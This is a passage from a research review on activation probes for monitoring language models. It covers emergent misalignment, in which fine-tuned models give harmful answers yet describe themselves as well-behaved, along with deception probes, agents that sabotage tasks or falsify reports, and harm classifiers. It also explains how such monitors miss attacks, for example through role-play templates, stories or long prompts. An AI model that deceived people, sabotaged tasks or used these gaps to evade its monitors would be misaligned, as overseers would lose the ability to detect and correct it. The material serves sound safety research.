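It's also unclear whether the low cosines reflect a difference between the two concepts. Harmful behaviour was measured through open-ended answers about topics such as discrimination, whereas self-assessment was measured by having the models choose labels and numbers. Llorente-Saguer found nearly perpendicular directions for a single concept by changing only how he read the same requests, and the two tasks here differ more than that.

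The self-assessment direction may represent mostly the words of the answer. When a model picks "evil" over "good", the chosen word is among the tokens whose activations are averaged, so a probe could just detect that word. That would explain why the self-assessment probes scored above 0.9 AUROC from the eighth layer onwards, with almost no variation between models or later layers. The harm probes, which had to classify varied prose, scored between 0.75 and 0.95 and did best in the middle layers. A probe that detects answer words would also transfer easily between models, as these did, and would fail on an open-ended answer about gender roles.

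Question format may be another confound. If one model rates itself misaligned mainly when choosing labels and another mainly when giving numbers, their self-assessment directions will differ even if the models represent misalignment in the same way. This might be why the cosine between self-assessment directions was only 0.13 for the financial and insecure code models but 0.89 for the legal and security models.

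A balanced test would place the same self-rating after both harmful and harmless answers, and different self-ratings after the same answer, reading every activation at the same token. A steering experiment would then need to check whether pushing the model along one direction changes only the matching behaviour. Until someone runs these tests, the behavioural results are better evidence of separation than the cosine similarities.

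### What character is an inverted model playing?

A model that behaves badly and calls itself well-behaved may still be playing a single consistent character, since a fraudster would also claim to be honest. Training on insecure code seems likely to teach such a character, because the assistant in the examples provides dangerous code without mentioning the flaw. Weckauff and colleagues instead favour the explanation that training strengthens traits that lead to harmful answers without much strengthening those that affect self-description. They don't know which property of the datasets causes this difference.

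Wang and colleagues' data could help test the fraudster explanation. For each field of advice, they wrote a set of obviously wrong answers and a set of subtly wrong ones, and training on either set produced broad misalignment. If concealment leads to an inverted self-description, models trained on the subtle sets should describe themselves as better behaved than those trained on the obvious sets.

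Self-description is also a poor guide to where a model lies on the Assistant Axis. A model could be far from its default role and still claim to be a cautious assistant, or be close to it and give harmful answers in its usual voice. Nobody seems to have measured where the inverted models lie on the axis, so we can't say whether they have kept the assistant persona or only its way of describing itself. Lu and colleagues leave the effect of training data on such positions to future work.

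Other researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is a change of persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 real user prompts was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. These correlations are between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the best layer, so the relation is probably weaker for single prompts.

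When a system prompt told the original models to be evil, the average correlation across four models was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model doesn't have an evil persona that appears everywhere. In OLMo 3.1 32B, however, the two correlations were nearly the same, at about −0.65 after fine-tuning and −0.66 with the evil prompt.

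The distance between the training task and the self-description question could explain the inverted models without assuming a deceptive character. A question about what sort of AI system the model is may be much further from a coding task than from a request for medical advice, in which case training on code would change the answer less than training on medical advice. This is easy to check with the existing models, but legal advice is hard to explain this way because it should be fairly similar to medical advice.

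*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. After such fine-tuning, role-playing models from four families gave more extreme answers, and their answers varied more when the researchers repeated a question. A model with this damage might well act one way and describe itself in another, but the Qwen models chose the same kind of description in at least 96 percent of cases, which is hard to reconcile with an unstable persona.

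### One misalignment direction or several

The persona account is simplest if the activations of every misaligned model shift in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that they do. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each of several models trained on different bad datasets and found cosines mostly above 0.8 between these directions, as Li, Dai and colleagues report. Intervening with one model's direction could also suppress misbehaviour in another.

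The shared structure may extend to the parts of the network that produce it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked each copy's attention heads by how far they pushed activations along the misalignment direction, and three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial model and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports model. Restoring those of random heads from the same layers had much less effect. However, the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

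All of this evidence comes from datasets in which a user asks for advice and receives a bad answer. Li, Dai and colleagues compared directions across formats, including code versions of datasets that originally contained advice or opinions.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
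| OLMo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The direction from the model trained on medical advice is more similar to the one from a model trained to like out-of-tune recorder solos than to the one from a model trained on the same medical advice written as code. The direction depends a good deal on format, perhaps because a model trained on code tends to put code into its misaligned answers. Format also affected behaviour. In OLMo, projecting out the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but projecting out the insecure code direction raised them to 15.3 percent. This is inconsistent with a single direction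 that works for all misaligned models.

An analysis on an online forum found several misalignment directions among six fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, none of them trained on code. The models fell into three groups. The directions for two medical models from different research teams had a cosine similarity of 0.85, and those for the financial and sports models had 0.75. The similarity was 0.41 between a model trained on profane but helpful answers and one trained on malicious answers. The angle between the medical group and the profane and malicious group was 100 degrees, a cosine of about −0.18. The analysis concludes that the groups are independent kinds of misalignment.

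That conclusion goes further than the analysis's evidence allows. The directions contrast activations on harmful and neutral prompts, so they may partly represent how each model reads a harmful request. Soligo and colleagues worked from the misaligned models' answers instead. Each direction also comes from the layer where it steered best, which can lower the cosines. The analysis's steering results also suggest some connection. Directions from the profane and malicious models had 57 to 64 percent of their usual effect on the models trained on bad advice, despite the angle between the directions. Directions from the bad-advice models had only 12 to 15 percent of their usual effect on the profane and malicious models.

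*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the misalignment persona in Qwen 2.5 models as partly shared and finds that it depends on the training method as well as the data. Training only small added matrices on insecure code made 3.4 percent of Qwen 2.5 32B's answers misaligned and moved its activations towards the persona direction. Training all the weights on the same data made 0.3 percent of answers misaligned and moved the activations slightly away from that direction.

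They also tried to prevent misalignment by steering a model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice. This increased misaligned answers from about 24 to about 50 percent, while steering away from random directions did not increase them. Nadaf's projection had the opposite effect, but he removed several directions completely and used a smaller model. Training may have compensated for the steering, with the compensation remaining after the steering stopped, but Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to the persona being only part of what the model learns from such data.

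Behaviour varies between misaligned models too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different mixes of misbehaviour. Some of the variation may come from trivial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to cure a misaligned model permanently.

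The evidence for a shared direction is therefore good for datasets of bad advice but weak for other datasets. Even a shared direction would not determine how a model describes itself. In Weckauff and colleagues' models, the harm directions of the medical and legal models were about as similar as those within the coherent group, with a cosine of at least 0.70, yet one model identified with the harmful system and the other with the well-behaved one. Some of that similarity is expected, because every model answered the same questions and the directions contrast harmful answers with harmless ones. The directions may represent the harm in the text more than the character of the model that wrote it.

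## What a monitor that reads one direction catches and misses

A single-direction monitor projects activations onto one direction and raises an alarm when the projection crosses a threshold. If the direction represents the wrong property, the monitor makes errors that measuring that property more accurately can't fix. The table applies three monitors, each of which measures its own property perfectly, to the four answers from the opening example.

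| Answer | Role monitor | Refusal monitor | Harm monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, kettle | No alarm, correct | No alarm, correct | No alarm, correct |
| Assistant, ransomware | Miss | Miss | Catch |
| Pirate, stew | False alarm | No alarm, correct | No alarm, correct |
| Villain, ransomware | Catch | Miss | Catch |

The refusal monitor flags nothing here because the model refused none of these requests. It mostly flags requests that the model is about to refuse anyway, including harmless ones such as the question about strangling options. An operator could use it to find people who keep making harmful requests, but it gives little warning of harmful answers. It is especially weak against role-play, which lowers the refusal signal.

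A real harm monitor also makes mistakes, which depend on where it reads the activations. If it reads them at the request, it can't catch a model that answers an innocent question with dangerous medical advice, as models with emergent misalignment do. Reading them during the answer can catch this, but only after the model has started writing.

### Ten thousand conversations

Harmful answers are rare in ordinary use, so a monitor's false alarms can easily outnumber its catches. Suppose an operator has 10,000 conversations, with these invented counts:

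| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| In the assistant role | 9,000 | 60 |
| Out of role | 900 | 40 |

Here, 4.3 percent of out-of-role conversations are harmful, compared with 0.7 percent of in-role conversations. Most harmful conversations still occur in role, because most conversations do.

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. A perfect role monitor flags all 940 out-of-role conversations, which include 40 of the 100 harmful ones, so its recall is 40 percent and its precision is 4 percent. An imperfect harm monitor might have a recall of 80 percent and also flag 1 percent of harmless conversations. It would flag 80 harmful conversations and 99 harmless ones, for a precision of 45 percent.

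An operator could combine the two monitors by acting when either raises an alarm or only when both do. To work out the results of either rule, we have to assume that the harm monitor has the same recall and false-alarm rate in and out of role.

| Monitor | Alarms | Harmful conversations found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 940 | 40 | 4% |
| Harm | 179 | 80 | 45% |
| Either | 1,078 | 88 | 8% |
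| Both | 41 | 32 | 78% |

Acting on either alarm catches eight more harmful conversations than the harm monitor alone, but adds 891 false alarms. Requiring both alarms removes 90 of the harm monitor's 99 false alarms, but misses 48 of the 80 harmful conversations it catches. In all 48, the model stayed in its usual role.

The assumption of independence could fail in two ways. First, role-play might hide harm from the harm monitor. If recall falls to 50 percent out of role, the harm monitor alone finds 68 harmful conversations, but acting on either alarm finds 88, so the role monitor now adds 20. Second, harmless fiction, such as a pirate's account of a sea battle, might look harmful. If the false-alarm rate out of role rises to 10 percent, requiring both alarms yields 122 alarms with a precision of only 26 percent.

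A role score can also help an operator sort the harm monitor's alarms without discarding any. Under the original assumptions, 78 percent of the alarms raised while the model is out of role are correct, compared with 35 percent of those raised while it is in role, so a reviewer with limited time could start with the out-of-role alarms. The role score also indicates whether activation capping might help.

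### Latent Guard

Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from their harm score, reads only the request and flags it if the score is above zero. The averages used to compute the score come from just 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The check adds almost no computation because the model already computes the necessary activations.

The table compares Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model fine-tuned to classify inputs as safe or unsafe. The jailbreak tests used only prompts that had succeeded against the model in question. The other two tests used harmless requests that the model had refused and harmful ones that it had accepted. Each cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy first.

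| Prompt type | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100.0% / 100.0% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100.0% / 97.8% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% / 0.0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Jailbreak template | 100.0% / 76.0% | 100.0% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmless but refused | 100.0% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |

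Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. Its largest loss was on templates in Qwen 2, where it missed nearly half of the harmful prompts. This result is relevant to role-play because Zhao and colleagues' example template tells the model to become a brash character called Tyrone before presenting the harmful request.

The loss could be consistent with Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that most of the difference between harmful and benign requests survives role-play, including in Qwen 2.5, if the persona shifts the scores of both. Suppose that a plain harmful request scores 0.07 and a plain harmless one −0.05, and that a persona template lowers both by 0.08, to −0.01 and −0.13. The gap is still 0.12, so a comparison within the template would show the harm signal intact, but Latent Guard's threshold is zero, so it would miss the harmful request. Even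 when a harm direction survives a change of persona, the operator may therefore have to adjust the monitor's threshold, using harmless requests in the same kind of framing.

The perfect scores on templates in the two Llama models are hard to interpret because every prompt in that test was harmful. A detector that flagged anything containing a persona template would also score 100 percent. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would show whether Latent Guard detects the harm or the template. The test on refused harmless requests measures false alarms, but those requests had no template. They also came from XSTest, which supplied some of the harmless examples for Latent Guard's averages, so Latent Guard had an advantage on that test.

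Latent Guard did much worse on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, its Qwen 2 version detected 34.0 percent of unsafe inputs and flagged 19.9 percent of safe ones. Llama Guard 3 detected 47.2 percent and flagged 7.4 percent. At these rates, the Qwen 2 version would find 34 of the 100 harmful conversations in the invented example and raise about 1,970 false alarms. Llama Guard 3 would find 47 and raise about 730. Latent Guard's Llama 2 version flagged 64.7 percent of ToxicChat's safe inputs.

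On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen 2 version detected between 20 and 51 percent of unsafe texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the same dataset, such as 50 for sexual content, raised this to between 83 and 95 percent. The comparison covers only unsafe texts, so we can't tell from it whether false alarms also rose. Many of these texts are also rants rather than instructions, so "the last token of the instruction" may not be a meaningful position in them.

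Latent Guard has one clear advantage over monitors that read refusal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models to comply, the harm score hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still flag new harmful requests. However, they produced the compliant training answers by steering the models against refusal, so the training targeted the models' willingness to answer. Other fine-tuning might affect the harm signal more.

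### A newer comparison on Gemini

Llama Guard 3 is a small model from 2024. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares probes with language models much stronger than Llama Guard 3. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on requests and detect attempts to get help with cyberattacks. The language models are Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests.

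Two of the probes are linear and learn a single direction. One averages the scores of all tokens, and the other takes the highest value of a running average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study passes the activations through a small neural network, learns how much weight to give each token, and takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

| Test | Linear, overall average | Linear, highest running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
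|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses: short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: attacks within long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
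| Misses: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The two linear probes differ mainly in how they combine scores across tokens. The first averages them, so it misses a harmful sentence in a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens because the sentence barely changes the average. The second finds the sentence, but it is also more prone to false alarms on long harmless prompts, which have many more chances to produce one high score. Even with a good harm direction, a monitor can fail because of how it combines the scores.

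The attacks in the last row are the closest to role-play. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a narrative around each one, and an automatic rater checked that the model's answer was still harmful. The selected probe missed over twice as many of these as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, although the two were about equally good on plain attacks. The probe that missed the fewest often raised false alarms elsewhere, including on 75 percent of a small set of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Fiction seems to make harm harder to detect from the request, but these results don't separate the effect of a persona from the effect of the story around it.

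### Persona coordinates for deception and sycophancy

Information about persona can also help a probe detect misconduct. Mahadik and Skapars tested this for deception and sycophancy. They expected probes that used only the activations' main persona components to transfer better to new datasets than probes that used every coordinate.

In the deception experiment, Llama 3.2 3B took on eight deceptive personas, seven honest ones and a default assistant. Each persona had two versions of its instructions and answered ten questions about whether to disclose damaging information, such as what to tell someone taking over a troubled project. Averaging the activations over each persona's answers gave one vector per persona. The first principal component of these vectors separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones, with the default assistant near the honest group. The result was similar for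 five sycophantic and five non-sycophantic personas, such as a flatterer and a sceptic.

They then scored each answer in ten evaluation datasets, five for each behaviour, on the first three components. A probe trained on these three scores from one dataset usually did better on another dataset than a probe trained on the full activations. The gains were largest where the full-activation probe transferred worst. Within a single dataset, the three-score probes sometimes did worse, which makes sense if full-activation probes gain accuracy from quirks of the dataset that don't occur elsewhere. Components computed from both sets of personas together also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. Results were broadly similar in a larger model, Llama 3 8B.

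Persona information helps to detect harmful behaviour, but this does not show that persona and harm are inseparable. Mahadik and Skapars chose the personas to be harmful or harmless, so the result would look the same if persona and harm had perpendicular directions and the components mixed them.

A persona component could detect sycophancy well but ransomware advice poorly. Deception and sycophancy are ways of treating a listener, so we expect them to be closely related to the speaker's character. The danger in ransomware instructions depends much less on who is speaking.

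Some of the gain may also come from using fewer dimensions. The training sets had between 84 and 599 examples, while the full activations have about 3,000 dimensions, so an ordinary probe has many ways to fit accidental patterns. Mahadik and Skapars therefore also tested random directions and principal components of the evaluation datasets. To test separability, they would need components from characters who differ in role but are equally honest, such as a pirate, a ghost and an accountant who all tell the truth. If probes on those components still detected deception in new datasets, role itself would carry information about deception.

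### Role-play and deception probes

Deception probes are particularly likely to confuse harmless role-play with misconduct, because role-play involves saying things the speaker doesn't believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers often can't say whether a probe should flag such cases. One prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene. It may have been writing a character's lie without trying to deceive anyone.

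Other tests supported this reading. When Smith and colleagues showed models the MASK prompts, the larger and newer models generally rated most of the prompts as unlikely to occur in real use. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always returned to its own identity. But when a prompt simply identified it as Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of that identity. The prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was mistaken but sincere.

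Some researchers look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, so they don't have to identify a motive. Smith and colleagues argue that role-play is still a problem. A model that knows it is playing a part could be seen as always saying something false, even when its character tells the truth, or fiction could be seen as not false at all. Two people could therefore label the same transcript differently and disagree about whether a probe was wrong.

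von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settled the matter by definition. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant would say, since the user sees the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. They then had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each question, they collected a false answer from the character and a true one from the default assistant.

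In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A monitor that detected only the role would score perfectly here, because every false answer came from a character and every true one from the assistant. In the second test, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt, so the role prompt no longer predicted the label. This resembles the balanced design, because truth varies while the assigned role stays fixed. The table gives AUROCs for six of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B. Values below 0.5 mean the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

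| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
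| True and false answers in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes did well in the first test but fell below chance in the second, so they must have relied heavily on something other than truth. The compliance test suggests that they were detecting whether the model followed instructions. In that test, the model had to answer a simple question in a format that only the wrong answer fit, and all five older probes in the table tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful than the right one. A model told to play a flat-earther is also following instructions when it denies that the Earth is round, so a probe that detects compliance would score that answer as honest.

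Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe avoids much of this problem because of how it was trained. Some training examples paired an instruction to answer wrongly with both a wrong answer that obeyed it and a right answer that disobeyed it, and the labels depended only on whether each answer was factually correct. The probe's perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising. Its result on the characters is better evidence, because the training data included no such characters. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe that reads replies to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar tests but only 0.171 on the characters.

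That probe also depends on how the model represents its own conduct after a direct question. This is a weakness because some fine-tuned models give harmful answers while describing themselves as well-behaved. Behavioural tests can't settle whether these models' activations after such a question would reveal the harm.

A probe that detects falsehood under role-play raises false alarms when the user wants fiction. Suppose half of the 900 harmless conversations out of role contain a false claim made in character, and a falsehood probe flags 90 percent of those 450. It would raise 405 false alarms, over four times as many as the harm monitor. Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, all 405 would be correct detections of lies. Improving the probe would add more such alarms, so the operator needs another signal, such as whether the user asked for the fiction.

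Training data can even reverse a truth probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that answer falsely because of instructions or rewards. Probes fitted only on compliant contexts had an AUROC near zero on deceptive contexts, meaning that they ranked almost every true-false pair the wrong way round. The activations therefore still carried information about truth. The paper reports an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer when the training data included both kinds of context.

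A probe can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes that detect falsification by AI agents. It replayed Gemini's transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8 percent of the falsifying runs at a 2 percent false-alarm rate, and only 18.9 percent at 1 percent.

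In 10,000 single-turn conversations, 100 of them deceptive, the looser setting, with a 2 percent false-alarm rate, would catch about 57 of the deceptive ones and raise about 198 false alarms. The stricter setting would catch 19 and raise 99 false alarms, so both its precision and its recall would be lower. These false-alarm rates apply to single turns, so a longer conversation is more likely to trigger at least one false alarm. If errors on different turns were independent, a harmless 20-turn conversation would have a 33 percent chance of doing so at the looser setting.

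Other results at strict thresholds are more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested falsehood probes on agents that sabotage their tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3, and more than the agent's own monitoring or self-reports. Picking the best probe for each agent somewhat inflates the probes' results, and the gap between probes and monitors was smaller by AUROC in one of the two settings.

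### Cheap probes with a second check

Developers can tolerate many false alarms from a probe if an alarm only triggers a closer look. In a cascade, a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes some of it to a slower, more accurate classifier. Suppose we loosen the threshold of the harm monitor in the invented example, so that it flags 95 of the 100 harmful conversations and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would then pass 1,085 conversations to the second classifier. If that classifier flags 95 percent of the harmful ones it receives and 5 percent of the harmless ones, the cascade would catch about 90 harmful conversations and raise about 50 false alarms, compared with 80 and 99 for the original monitor.

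This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. If both wrongly flag the same harmless chemistry questions, the second stage will clear fewer false alarms than calculated. It also can't catch harmful conversations that the first stage misses.

The role monitor is more useful in a cascade than as an alarm. If the cascade passed on every conversation flagged by either the role monitor or the original harm monitor, the second stage would receive 1,078 conversations, 88 of them harmful. Loosening the harm monitor's threshold instead would catch slightly more harmful conversations while passing on nearly the same total. But if role-play lowers the harm monitor's recall, the role monitor protects against that failure because it still passes on the out-of-role conversations.

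Anthropic has tested a cascade on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations throughout each exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then decides from a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights of 55 percent for the probe and 45 percent for the classifier.

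In an evaluation on production traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. Refusing every exchange the probe flagged would therefore have stopped roughly a hundred times as many. The full system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a Haiku-sized classifier on every exchange.

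The probe learns one direction in a vector that joins the activations from every layer. In a test on an earlier Claude model, probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on averages over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd token would not trigger an alarm. They gave more weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, because a dangerous answer can begin with harmless text.

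They also measured how similar the errors of different detectors were. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This helps explain why combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, even though two classifiers used more compute. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, but the second stage can correct these false alarms.

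In Google DeepMind's cascade, Kramár and colleagues use the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and pass on only the uncertain cases in between. Sending 8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainties were large. They say their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

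*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found the same benefit from sending uncertain cases to a second model, even when that model alone performed worse than the probe. The probes were meant to detect conversations with serious consequences, but humour and certain words could make them flag trivial ones. A second model that reads the whole text might recognise a joke, or a pirate's threat in a children's story, as harmless.

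Activation monitors can still fail when someone deliberately tries to evade them, and neither laboratory claims its system is unbeatable. Both measured false alarms across ordinary traffic as a whole. Harmless role-play may be only a small part of that traffic, so the overall rate could be low even if the rate for users who write fiction is much higher.
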